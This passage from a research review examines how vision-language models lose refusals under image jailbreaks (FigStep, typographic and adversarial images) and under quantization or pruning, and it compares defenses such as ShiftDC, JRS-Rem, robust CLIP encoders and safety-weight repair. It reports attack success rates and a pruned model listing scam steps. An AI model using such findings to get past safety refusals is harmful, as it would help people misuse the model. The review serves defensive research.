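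The shift also predicted which attacks worked. Its cosine similarity to the direction from harmful to harmless text was above 0.7 for inputs that got past the model's refusals, and below 0.2 for those that did not. A correction called ShiftDC removes only the part of the shift along that direction. On FigStep, it cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 62.4% to 8.5%.

ShiftDC uses the model's own caption of the image as its reference for where the model's internal state should be. It should therefore help only if the model has already perceived the harm well enough to describe it. Although the paper calls the problem "safety perception distortion", the correction's success suggests that the model perceives the harm but doesn't convey it effectively to its safety mechanisms.

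### Missing the harm, or recognising it and complying

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, dispute the idea that images keep the model from recognizing harm. They object that the evidence comes from requests in which a picture replaces the harmful words. For example, a question about hacking becomes a question about "this activity" beside an image of a hacker. The model might comply because the wording is vague, or because a picture can't convey something as abstract as fraud.

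The researchers kept the typed request plainly harmful and added an image. In the middle and later layers, a classifier could almost perfectly separate harmless inputs, harmful inputs that the model refused, and harmful inputs that it answered. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about danger or illegality. They conclude that the model detects the harm but fails to refuse.

That conclusion is convincing for harm in typed words, which all of these inputs contained. But the classifier could have relied on the words alone, so the results don't show that the model recognises harm in a picture.

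Wei and Li's group then computed a jailbreak direction, d, which runs from the average state of refused harmful inputs to the average state of answered ones. The jailbreak-related shift is the part of the image's effect that lies along d, and their correction, JRS-Rem, subtracts it:

s = (h_image − h_text) · d

h_corrected = h_image − s · d

In two dimensions, for example, let d be (1, 0), the text-only state (−2, 1) and the state with the image (1, 3). The image has moved the state by (3, 2), so s is 3 and the corrected state is (−2, 3). The correction returns the first number to its text-only value and leaves the second, which stands for everything else the image contributed, at 3. JRS-Rem corrects the state only when s is more than 0.2 times the length of the whole shift, which leaves most harmless inputs unchanged.

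Since d comes from comparing refused and answered inputs, it is bound to separate them to some extent. The stronger evidence is that shifting the model's state along d made LLaVA-1.5-7B comply with 68 to 80 per cent of the inputs it had refused.

Wei and colleagues also compared the three corrections on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using HADES, another benchmark of harmful requests with matching images, and MM-Vet, a test of general ability. The first two columns give attack success rates in per cent for images that combine a generated picture with harmful text.

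| Correction | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 | 32.1 |
| CMRM | 74.5 | 48.7 | 15.3 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9 | 45.7 | 30.0 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4 | 11.7 | 31.6 |

CMRM does much worse here than in its original experiments, where it restored safety nearly to the text-only level and lowered scores on two tests of ability by about two points. The datasets differ, and this comparison comes from the JRS-Rem paper, so the size of JRS-Rem's lead is uncertain. The ranking makes sense, though, because CMRM removes the general effect of an image, while JRS-Rem targets the difference between refusing and complying.

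JRS-Rem was less effective when the harmful content was in the image. On that version of HADES, it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate only from 67.0 to 35.3 per cent. Some of the remaining failures may be perceptual, because this kind of correction cannot restore visual evidence that never reached the backbone. In ShareGPT4V, a similar model trained on better captions, JRS-Rem lowered the rate from 66.8 to 9.2 per cent.

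### When the model can't perceive the harm

*ShieldCLIP* (2026) describes an encoder designed to suppress explicit visual content. The ordinary LLaVA model in that study produced harmful text for 9 to 59 per cent of unsafe images, depending on their source. With ShieldCLIP as its encoder, the rate was 12.5 per cent on one collection of explicit images and 6.2 per cent on another. In the examples, the model gives a milder description of the scene. The encoder lowers the attack success rate by deliberately impairing the model's perception, without adding any refusals.

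Reading text is also partly a separate function within the encoder. *Dyslexify* (2025) traced it to a set of attention heads in the later half of CLIP's layers, which pass information about written text to the vector that summarises the whole image. Switching these heads off improved performance by up to 22 per cent on images with misleading text and reduced it by less than 1 per cent on ordinary images. The tests measured image classification, and LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch vectors instead of the summary vector, so switching the heads off might not protect it as well from typographic attacks.

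A model that can partly read the text in an image may be more dangerous than one that can't read it at all. Ren and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 could not transcribe the text in FigStep images, but when they matched each visual token to the closest word in the backbone's vocabulary, they found fragments such as "method" and "illegal". The model still complied with 48 per cent of the FigStep requests, possibly because it received enough of the text to answer but too little to refuse reliably.

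Qwen2.5-VL read the same kind of image correctly and complied with even more of the requests (60 per cent), so better perception alone doesn't guarantee a refusal. How the request reaches the language model may not explain all of these failures, because FigStep also encourages the model to fill in a list item by item, and some of its requests are for professional advice, which models often answer. In Li and Zhang's tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused most harmful requests in plain print.

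### Changing the encoder and leaving the backbone alone

The clearest evidence that the encoder can affect safety comes from *Robust CLIP* (2024). The researchers retrained CLIP to resist small pixel changes, then put it into LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining anything else. Their method, FARE, minimises the worst error that a small perturbation δ can cause:

max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖², with no pixel value changing by more than ε

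Here x is the image, φ₀ the original encoder and φ the new one. Because the target is the original encoder's output, the existing projector and backbone can still use the new encoder. The researchers optimised attack images against each version of the model and paired them with 40 harmful requests. The table shows how many of the 40 led to harmful output. TeCoA is an earlier method that trains on labelled images.

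| Largest change to a pixel value (out of 255) | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean image) | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

The backbone is identical in all three columns, so the encoder must account for the difference. The sample is small, and the researchers warn that they may have overestimated robustness because of the attack they used.

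Experiments on image captions also trace this weakness to the encoder. Attack images made for OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model but can use the same CLIP encoder, cut LLaVA's caption score from about 115 to 25. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports the reverse test, in which the language model stayed the same and the encoder changed. Images that reduced an ordinary LLaVA's score to 2 left a version with a FARE encoder at 114.

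Robust encoders lose some perceptual ability. In Malik and colleagues' tests, accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 42.9 per cent with ordinary CLIP to 31.0 with FARE. With a newer encoder, trained from the start on perturbed images and their captions, accuracy was 39.0. Malik and colleagues also report much less toxic output under image jailbreaks, but they retrained the projector and backbone around each encoder, so that result doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

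Training the projector and language model on perturbed images did not make up for a fragile encoder. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, this training lowered the average caption score on clean images from 100 to 55, and the strongest attack still reduced the score to zero.

### Adding safety modules at the projector

An earlier approach left the encoder unchanged and added a second path from it to the backbone. In *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models*, Liu, Nie and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B an extra "safety projector", trainable safety tokens, and a classifier that predicts the type and level of risk. They first trained these modules with the encoder and backbone frozen. The classifier identified the type of risk with an average accuracy of 94 per cent.

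That accuracy suggests that the ordinary encoder already captured much of the information needed to recognise harm, but the original projector and backbone did not turn it into refusals. On pornographic images, for instance, the classifier was 99 per cent accurate, while the original LLaVA scored only 1.19 out of 10 for safety.

The complete system raised the average safety score on a broader benchmark from 6.39 to 8.26. This gain can't be attributed to the new modules alone, because the second training stage also changed the backbone, and the system adds safety prompts to the user's text when the classifier detects a risk.

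### Is the vision pathway normally a safeguard?

These experiments show that engineers can make the vision side a safeguard, but not that it normally is one. In the first row of the *Robust CLIP* table, which covers clean images, the robust encoders made no real difference, with 13 or 14 harmful outputs against 12. They protected the model only from an attack that works through the encoder. In the VLSafe tests, the ordinary vision pathway made typed requests much less safe, and removing the image was the best protection.

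The objection is weaker when the harm appears only in the image. Most of the newer models in Li and Zhang's tests usually refused these inputs. Although an ordinary encoder doesn't determine whether a request is acceptable, the backbone needs the encoder's information about a harmful picture to refuse it.

Compressing the vision pathway could therefore weaken refusals even though the pathway isn't itself a safeguard. If compression makes an image's content harder to recognize, the model should produce fewer harmful answers as well as fewer refusals. If the content stays recognizable but the visual tokens move further from those the backbone learned to handle, the model could lose its refusals, including refusals of typed requests, while keeping its ability to answer.

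## How can such unequal parts be compared, and which loses more ability?

The language backbone usually loses more ability than the image encoder when developers store both with the same number of bits per weight. But the backbone is often more than ten times larger, so compressing it also saves far more memory. Relative to its size, the encoder is often more sensitive. These findings come from ordinary tests, such as questions about pictures, and do not carry over directly to refusal.

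### How unequal the parts are

*Hierarchical Safety Realignment* gives the percentage of weights in each part of six models with 7 to 11 billion weights. The table shows three of these models.

| Model | Backbone | Image encoder | Projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 95.4 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 91.6 | 8.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.3 | 8.2 | not listed |

The remaining 6.6 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL appears only as "other".

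Going from 16 bits to 4 saves three quarters of a part's memory. In LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, the savings as a share of the whole model's weight memory are

backbone: 0.75 × 95.4% = 71.6%

encoder: 0.75 × 4.3% = 3.2%

Even deleting the encoder would save only 4.3 per cent. Quantizing about one and a half of the backbone's 32 layers would save as much as quantizing the encoder to 4 bits.

Many researchers therefore compress only the backbone, as *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* does in its pruning. *MODE* (2026), a quantization method for models with several specialised sub-networks, keeps the vision side at full precision in its main experiments. In an additional test on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, storing the encoder and projector at 4 bits saved only about 0.8 gigabytes. This also lowered average accuracy by a further 1.7 per cent when the backbone was at 3 bits, and by a further 1.5 per cent when it was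 at 2 bits.

### Three yardsticks for "more harm"

The simplest way to compare the two parts is at equal bit width, or equal sparsity for pruning. A researcher stores the backbone at 4 bits in one version of the model and the encoder at 4 bits in another, then compares how many refusals each version loses. A second way is to compress each part until it frees the same number of gigabytes. A third is to compress each part until the model loses the same amount of accuracy on ordinary tests, then compare refusals.

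An invented example shows how these can conflict. Suppose a 10-gigabyte model has 9.6 gigabytes in a 24-layer backbone and 0.4 in the encoder. The last column shows the number of refusals lost on 100 harmful requests.

| Version | Memory saved | Accuracy lost | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole backbone at 4 bits | 7.2 GB | 4 points | 8 |
| One backbone layer at 4 bits | 0.3 GB | 0 points | 1 |
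| Encoder at 4 bits | 0.3 GB | 1 point | 5 |
| Encoder at 3 bits | 0.3 GB | 4 points | 8 |

At equal bit width, compressing the backbone does more harm, losing 8 refusals compared with 5 for the encoder. When each saves 0.3 gigabytes, compressing the encoder does more harm, losing 5 refusals compared with 1 for the backbone. When each lowers accuracy by 4 points, the harm is equal.

Comparing by memory suits a developer who has to fit a model onto a particular device. Comparing by accuracy is better for testing whether refusal is especially fragile, because it separates lost refusals from general damage. Most published comparisons use equal bit width, which is the easiest to arrange.

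However, the same bit width may not distort both parts equally. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Bi-VLM* that outliers make up about 5 per cent of the weights in vision encoders but only about 1 per cent in language backbones. Outliers make rounding coarser for the weights around them, so 4-bit quantization may distort an encoder more than a backbone.

Matching the parts by how far compression changes their outputs isn't necessarily an improvement, because a smaller change doesn't reliably mean better performance. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) found this in *Beyond Reconstruction Loss in Post-Training Quantization* when they compared several 3-bit versions of InternVL2-8B. The version with the smallest output error, 1.85, averaged 72.3 per cent on five tasks. The version with the best average had a larger error, 2.34, though its average was only slightly higher, at 72.6 per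 cent.

Matching by accuracy has a similar weakness, because the result depends on the choice of tests. When Kang and colleagues simply rounded LLaVA-OneVision-7B to 3 bits, its average score over five tasks fell by 4.2 points. Accuracy fell by only 1.3 points on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, but by 11.1 on ChartQA, which requires reading charts.

Token pruning is also hard to compare by memory saved, because it removes no weights and instead reduces computation and the size of the key-value cache. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, dropping three quarters of the visual tokens frees about 225 megabytes of cache per image. Storing the encoder's roughly 300 million weights at 4 bits saves about 450 megabytes, however many images the model processes.

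### Quantizing one part at a time

Das, La and colleagues (2026) made the fullest comparison at practical bit widths in *Towards Understanding Best Practices for Quantization of Vision-Language Models*. They quantized the parts of BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5-7B, separately and together, to between 2 and 8 bits.

They used two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, that are much better than plain rounding. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence, adjusting the remaining ones to compensate for the errors so far. AWQ uses sample inputs to find the roughly 1 per cent of weights that matter most, and rescales them so that rounding damages them less.

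When the researchers quantized one part of BLIP-2 at a time and asked it questions about images, accuracy usually fell first for the backbone, then for the encoder. The module that connects the two was the least sensitive. Quantizing the encoder to low bit widths reduced accuracy sharply with GPTQ but hardly at all with AWQ.

Das and colleagues also estimated each part's importance. They trained a statistical model to predict accuracy from the number of bits in each part, then calculated how much of the variation each part explained. The table shows the encoder's share as a percentage. The backbone accounts for nearly all of the rest.

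| Model and task | With GPTQ | With AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, questions (VQAv2) | 27.9 | 6.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, questions (GQA) | 20.9 | 5.4 |
| BLIP-2, questions (VQAv2) | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| BLIP-2, questions (GQA) | 22.6 | 1.0 |
| BLIP-2, captions (COCO) | 50.4 | 17.1 |

In every question-answering test, the backbone accounts for more than 70 per cent of the importance. The paper's abstract describes the encoder and backbone as comparably important, which is true of captioning with GPTQ but not of these tests.

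The encoder still matters more than its size suggests. It holds 4.3 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's weights but accounts for five to six times that share of the importance with GPTQ, and slightly more than that share with AWQ. These importance shares cover all the bit widths tested, including 2-bit versions that may barely work, so they don't measure the loss at any one setting. Both methods kept the models close to full accuracy at an average of 3.5 to 4.5 bits per weight.

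*Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) compares the backbone and the encoder directly at equal bit width. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost about 3 per cent of its accuracy when the backbone's weights and activations were stored at 4 bits, and about 1 per cent when the encoder's were. The paper therefore recommends 8 bits for the backbone and 4 for the encoder. That makes sense for speed and accuracy, but it saves less memory than the opposite choice. The backbone has about ten times as many weights as the encoder, so its loss per weight was smaller.

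Other results suggest that a good method can keep the loss from compressing the encoder very small. *Quant Experts* (2026) reports negligible further loss when its method also quantizes the encoder and the projector.

### What happens at one bit

Wang and Huang's group quantized much further, storing most weights with a single bit. Each of these weights keeps little more than its sign, and groups of weights share a scale. The table gives scores after they quantized only one part of the model at a time. MME Perception has yes/no questions about pictures, MMMU has university-level questions with images, and VizWiz has questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

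| Model | Test | Uncompressed | Encoder | Projector | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-Vision 11B | MME Perception | 1,447 | 1,095 | 1,446 | 1,098 |
| | MMMU | 42.8 | 34.9 | 42.8 | 25.6 |
| | VizWiz | 59.7 | 55.3 | 59.8 | 35.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | MME Perception | 1,578 | 1,180 | 1,539 | 1,024 |
| | MMMU | 49.6 | 44.3 | 49.0 | 31.3 |
| | VizWiz | 60.4 | 56.3 | 60.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MME Perception | 1,684 | 1,233 | 1,708 | 1,204 |
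| | MMMU | 51.0 | 43.8 | 50.8 | 35.3 |
| | VizWiz | 70.4 | 56.1 | 70.3 | 59.9 |

Quantizing the projector had almost no effect on scores. Quantizing the encoder and quantizing the backbone lowered MME Perception scores by similar amounts, but quantizing the backbone did far more damage on MMMU, which requires knowledge and reasoning. On VizWiz, quantizing the encoder did slightly more damage in two of the three models. A comparison based on accuracy could therefore favour either part, depending on the test.

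Compressing the backbone also lowered ScienceQA accuracy more than compressing the vision encoder did. Llama 3.2-Vision fell from 85.8 to 71.4 per cent with a 1-bit encoder and to 13.0 per cent with a 1-bit backbone. Thirteen per cent is worse than guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. ScienceQA is a weak test of vision because, as *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026) points out, some questions that come with an image can be answered without it.

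The scores in the table closely match those that Wang and colleagues report elsewhere for BiLLM, an earlier 1-bit method. With their own method, more of the loss comes from outside the backbone. Quantizing only the backbone of Qwen2.5-VL-7B left its MME Perception score at 1,691, slightly above the original, while quantizing the whole model lowered it to 1,459. LLaVA-OneVision's score fell by 121 points with only the backbone quantized and by 515 with everything quantized. Since quantizing the projector does so little damage, most of the extra loss probably comes from the encoder. Llama 3.2-Vision is an exception, losing 131 points when only the backbone was quantized and only 7 more when the rest was quantized too.

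### Small models on edge hardware

The vision encoder and language backbone are closer in size in small models, because an encoder of about 400 million weights can work with a backbone of almost any size. In *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five models with up to 3.6 billion weights on two small NVIDIA computers, the Jetson Orin NX and AGX. They compressed the backbone to 4 bits but the encoder and projector only to 8, because they expected the vision side to be more fragile. The table shows the change in total MME score, out of 2,800.

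| Model | Encoder's share of weights | Backbone at 4 bits, NX / AGX | Encoder at 8 bits, NX / AGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12.6% | +56 / +86 | −48 / +45 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 12.7% | +40 / +45 | −14 / −7 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 11.4% | −62 / −59 | +7 / −1 |
| LLaVA-OV-0.5B | 38.6% | −220 / −156 | +7 / −4 |
| Kosmos-2.5 | 37.3% | −11 / −12 | +4 / +1 |

The same change to Qwen3-VL-2B's encoder lowered its score by 48 points on one computer and raised it by 45 on the other, so small differences mean little. The clearest result is that LLaVA-OV-0.5B lost 11 to 16 per cent of its score with a 4-bit backbone. Shin and colleagues argue that mixture-of-experts (MoE) backbones, which run only some of their specialised sub-networks for each token, tolerate quantization better. That explanation is uncertain because they list Qwen3-VL-2B's backbone as "Dense/MoE", which leaves its type unclear.

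These experiments can't show that encoders are more robust, because they used half as many bits for the backbone as for the encoder. They also show that the encoder isn't much smaller than the backbone in every model. Storing LLaVA-OV-0.5B's encoder at 4 bits would save about 29 per cent of the model's weight memory, compared with 3.2 per cent for LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, so a developer of small models has a reason to compress the encoder.

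### Losing the ability to read

Compressing the visual tokens damages some abilities much more than others, and it damages reading most. In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on 1,000 questions from each of several benchmarks. POPE questions are about whether a particular object is in the picture, and TextVQA questions are about writing in a photograph. The compressed figures are averages over several token limits for VisionZip, which keeps the tokens that receive the most attention in the encoder and merges the others into a few more.

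| Model | Tokens kept | POPE, full | POPE, compressed | TextVQA, full | TextVQA, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32–192 | 84.6 | 80.1 | 60.3 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32–96 | 86.3 | 83.6 | 88.6 | 40.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 32–128 | 82.2 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 50.3 |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost less than 3 points on POPE but more than half of its accuracy on TextVQA. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on POPE, which makes losses there look smaller, but this effect is far too small to explain the gap. A few of the many patches that a bus covers may be enough to recognise it, whereas a word can depend on two or three patches, and losing one may make it unreadable.

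*VPRune* (2026) reports the same pattern, with several pruning methods staying near full accuracy on a version of POPE while losing much more on TextVQA and ChartQA. A good POPE score is therefore not evidence that a compressed model can still read text in images.

The loss depends on how visual tokens are removed as well as how many. In *When Text Matters* (2026), removing 70 per cent of them with an older method, FastV, lowered ChartQA accuracy from 83.5 to 43.6 per cent, while MMMU fell only from 51.7 to 49.4. The paper's own method kept ChartQA at 78.2 per cent with the same number of tokens.

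Poor reading also distorts the results of typographic attacks. If we ignore harmful answers to misread requests, then

attack success rate = share of requests read × share of those complied with

Suppose a model reads 90 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 40 per cent of those, for an attack success rate of 36 per cent. After compression, it reads only 45 per cent but complies with 60 per cent of those, so the rate falls to 27 per cent. The model appears safer by the usual measure, even though it complies more often with the harmful requests it reads.

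TextVQA may exaggerate this problem, since the writing in photographs is often small or partly hidden, while a typographic attack can use large, clear print. Researchers can check whether the compressed model still reads the attacks by asking it to transcribe each image, then excluding the ones it misreads, as in *MMJailBench*. The same check would help after quantizing an encoder, which could also make text harder for the model to read.

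### Why accuracy is a poor guide to refusal

Ordinary accuracy and refusal can change independently, so the component studies don't establish that compressing the backbone also does more harm to refusal. Switching off the text safety neurons weakened refusal but barely changed accuracy on MMLU, so an ordinary benchmark would have missed nearly all of that damage.

The encoder's small loss of ability doesn't mean that compressing it is safe either. The tests with blank images showed that visual tokens can weaken refusal even when the image contains nothing to misread.

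Compression methods can also affect accuracy and safety differently. In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, pruning Qwen2.5-VL with Wanda preserved slightly more of its ordinary accuracy than pruning with SparseGPT, but far less of its safety.

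## What happens to refusal when the language backbone is compressed?

Compressing the language backbone can remove many refusals while barely changing ordinary accuracy. How many it removes depends heavily on the model and the compression method. Using the pruning method Wanda to set half of the weights in Qwen2.5-VL's backbone to zero raised the model's attack success rate from 1.9 to 14.5 per cent, whereas pruning with SparseGPT raised it only to 3.1 per cent. Quantizing a backbone to 4 bits has similarly uneven effects, although most of that evidence comes from text-only models.

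### Pruning half of the backbone

The pruning results come from *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, which covers six models with 7 to 11 billion weights. The researchers pruned only the language backbone. Their sample data for Wanda were harmless images with harmless instructions. They gave each model, before and after pruning, 968 harmful requests with images from the SafeBench and Ch³Ef benchmarks, then used Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety classifier, to classify the answers.

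The table shows the results, as percentages, at 50 per cent sparsity. Accuracy is the average score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, and DocVQA, which has questions about scanned documents.

| Model | Attack success, original | Attack success, pruned | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.88 | 14.47 | 90.8 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.77 | 22.24 | 85.9 | 76.1 |
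| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.69 | 8.98 | 76.4 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.85 | 17.71 | 75.9 | 70.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.69 | 17.60 | 70.2 | 65.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.30 | 18.12 | 71.1 | 65.0 |

All six models became less safe. Qwen2.5-VL is the most worrying case because it lost only about 2 points of accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably have approved it. The LLaVA-NeXT models changed less but were much less safe to begin with. Even after pruning, Qwen2.5-VL had a slightly lower attack success rate than the unpruned Mistral and Vicuna versions of LLaVA-NeXT.

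In one example, the user asks Qwen2.5-VL how to set up a fake investment to scam people. The original model refuses. The pruned model says that fraud is illegal and unethical, then lists the steps anyway. It evidently still recognises the harm, at least in typed text, but this no longer leads it to refuse.

The choice of pruning method mattered more than the small differences in accuracy would suggest. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL, again with half of the backbone's weights removed:

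| Method | Attack success (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.88 | 90.8 |
| SparseGPT | 3.10 | 87.3 |
| SNIP | 6.36 | 88.7 |
| Wanda | 14.47 | 88.6 |
| Wanda, two zeros in every four weights | 13.93 | 84.1 |

SNIP uses gradients to estimate how much removing each weight would worsen the model's answers. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes, which Wanda doesn't do. That adjustment may have preserved the refusals, but the methods also score weights differently, so the comparison can't show whether it did. A developer choosing among the first three methods by accuracy alone would have ranked SparseGPT last, although it was by far the safest.

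The researchers also varied the sparsity, using Wanda on Qwen2-VL:

| Sparsity | Attack success (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.77 | 85.9 |
| 40% | 10.69 | 82.8 |
| 50% | 22.24 | 76.1 |
| 60% | 27.05 | 48.2 |

Attack success doubled between 40 and 50 per cent sparsity. Between 50 and 60 per cent, it rose by only 5 points while accuracy fell by 28. By then the model may have been too damaged to give many usable answers, including harmful ones.

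### Why Wanda removes the wrong weights

*Hierarchical Safety Realignment* proposes that Wanda removes weights needed for refusal because they matter little on harmless sample data. To test the idea, the researchers scored the weights of Qwen2.5-VL twice, once on harmless examples and once on harmful requests paired with refusals. They took the top 10 per cent of weights from each ranking and measured the overlap in every layer:

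overlap = (weights in both sets) ÷ (weights in either set)

In the attention blocks, the overlap was smallest in the middle layers. Li and colleagues found most of the text safety neurons in those same layers, so pruning guided by harmless data has the most opportunity to damage refusal there.

The damage doesn't depend on images. When the researchers pruned the text-only Llama-3.1-8B in the same way, it answered 23 of 100 harmful requests, up from 4, while its accuracy on a set of yes/no questions stayed at 82.2 per cent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the number of harmful requests answered rose from 0 to 6. So pruning must harm refusal itself, not only the backbone's handling of visual tokens.

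### Putting a few weights back

The repair method restores a very small number of the pruned weights. To choose them, it first identifies the attention heads that matter most for safety, then the important weights inside those heads.

To rank the heads, the researchers nearly silence one at a time by multiplying its matrices by a number close to zero. They run the original model and the altered one on harmful inputs and find the main directions along which each model's activations vary. A head's importance is the total angle between the two sets of directions:

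importance = θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + …

Here θ₁ is the angle between the first direction in the original model and the first direction in the altered one, θ₂ is the angle between the second directions, and so on. A large total means the head strongly influences how the model represents harmful requests.

Within the top-ranked heads, the researchers use the two weight rankings described above. They restore

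(top q for safety ∩ top p_max for ordinary use) − top p for ordinary use

where p is the share of weights that pruning kept. For LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, p was 50 per cent, q was 35 and p_max was 70. Suppose a weight is in the top 10 per cent for safety. If it ranks 60 per cent of the way down the ordinary list, pruning removed it and the repair restores it. If it ranks 90 per cent of the way down, it stays at zero, because the method avoids weights that contribute almost nothing to ordinary tasks.

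In Qwen2.5-VL after Wanda, the repair lowered attack success from 14.47 to 11.02 per cent. The share of the lost safety that it recovered is

(14.47 − 11.02) ÷ (14.47 − 1.88) = 3.45 ÷ 12.59 = 27.4%

Of the 968 requests, the original model answered 18 harmfully, the pruned model 139 and the repaired model 106. The repaired model is still about six times as likely to comply as the original. But the method restored only about two in every million pruned weights, so the improvement supports the idea that a small number of weights have a disproportionate effect on refusal.

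Recovery in the other five models ranged from 15 to 104 per cent. The highest figure, for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, is less impressive than it seems, because pruning had added only 28 harmful answers and the repair removed 29.

Restoring more weights doesn't reliably lower attack success. Fully restoring the chosen heads of Qwen2.5-VL put back about 650 times as many weights as the selective repair, yet attack success on SafeBench was 9.4 per cent rather than 9.0, a difference of two requests. In LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, raising q from 35 to 50 per cent increased attack success from 14.6 to 16.0 per cent. The researchers infer that some weights weaken refusal.

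### Can light pruning make a model safer?

If some weights work against refusal, removing a few weights might make a model safer. Hasan, Rugina and Wang reported a similar effect in *Pruning for Protection* (2024), where language models became safer at low sparsity. They attributed the improvement to sharper attention.

By contrast, *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that removing just 10 or 20 per cent of the weights severely destabilised refusals in text-only models. The pruning methods may explain the difference. The 2026 paper removed the smallest weights, a method that did far more damage than Wanda in Chhabra and Khalili's comparison. *Pruning for Protection* also studied resistance to jailbreaks, which can improve even as a model gets worse at refusing plain harmful requests.

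Neither result involves images. The lowest sparsity in the vision-language experiments was 40 per cent, and at that level the attack success rate against Qwen2-VL had already risen by about 4 points. Light pruning may help some models, but relying on it without testing the particular model and method would be unwise.

### Quantizing LLaVA's backbone

Quantization is more common than pruning in practice, but researchers have tested its effect on refusal mostly in text-only models. Elluru and colleagues appear to have run the only direct test on vision-language models. Kundu, Bhiwandiwalla and colleagues (2025) cover other kinds of harm in a larger benchmark, *LVLM-Compress-Bench*. They quantized the backbones of four LLaVA models with 7 or 13 billion weights, storing the backbone's weights at 3 or 4 bits with AWQ and its key-value cache at 2 to 8 bits with several methods. They didn't compress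 the image encoder or the projector.

Their trustworthiness tests measured whether the models described objects that weren't there, showed gender or racial bias, or used toxic or stereotyped language about people in pictures, but none measured refusal.

Careful quantization had little effect. The best cache method gives each group of 128 numbers its own scale. At 2 bits, it didn't noticeably increase bias, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, rose from 88.2 to 88.7. Combining the 2-bit cache with 4-bit weights also left toxicity close to its original level. Using fewer bits, especially for the weights, significantly changed the measures of language about people.

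Kundu and colleagues found that cruder quantization methods appeared to reduce bias and stereotyping because the models were giving wrong or empty answers, which contain no stereotypes. Quantizing the whole cache to 4 bits with a single scale cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, from 31.3 to 0.9. The same method left LLaVA-1.6-13B with an MM-Vet score of 1.7 but a POPE score of 88.24, the same as the original model's.

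### Refusal with 4-bit weights

In text-only models, the effect of 4-bit weights ranges from negligible to disastrous. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about seven billion weights. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary text stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits:

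| Model | Change in refusal with AWQ (points) | Change with GPTQ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −61.8 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | – | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −22.7 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | −15.9 | −12.3 |

The smallest model lost the most and the largest lost the least, which is somewhat reassuring for vision-language models with backbones of seven billion weights or more. But the loss doesn't depend only on the number of bits. Q4_K_M, another format that averages a little over 4 bits per weight, is popular for running models on personal computers. As judged by a language model, it changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models, while AWQ changed it by as much as 56.8 points.

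Kadadekar also looked for an internal cause. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this was true in general and didn't predict which models would lose their refusals. The refusal direction didn't predict this either, and it hardly moved even in the models that had lost most of their refusals. A developer apparently can't tell from these simple internal measurements whether a quantized model still refuses, and has to test it on harmful requests.

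Human raters found a much smaller effect in a slightly larger model. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) asked five linguists to judge Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 1,067 sensitive questions. The original model gave unsafe answers 7.4 per cent of the time, compared with 7.8 per cent at 4 bits with a method called QUIK and 13.5 per cent at 2 bits with another method. Garbled or repetitive answers also rose at 2 bits, from 0.7 to 6.3 per cent.

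The compression method that best preserves safety in one model may be the worst for another. QUIK left Llama's share of safe answers unchanged, as scored by an automatic judge, but lowered Mistral-7B's by 8.4 points. AWQ lowered Llama's by 3.6 points and Mistral's by only 1.7.

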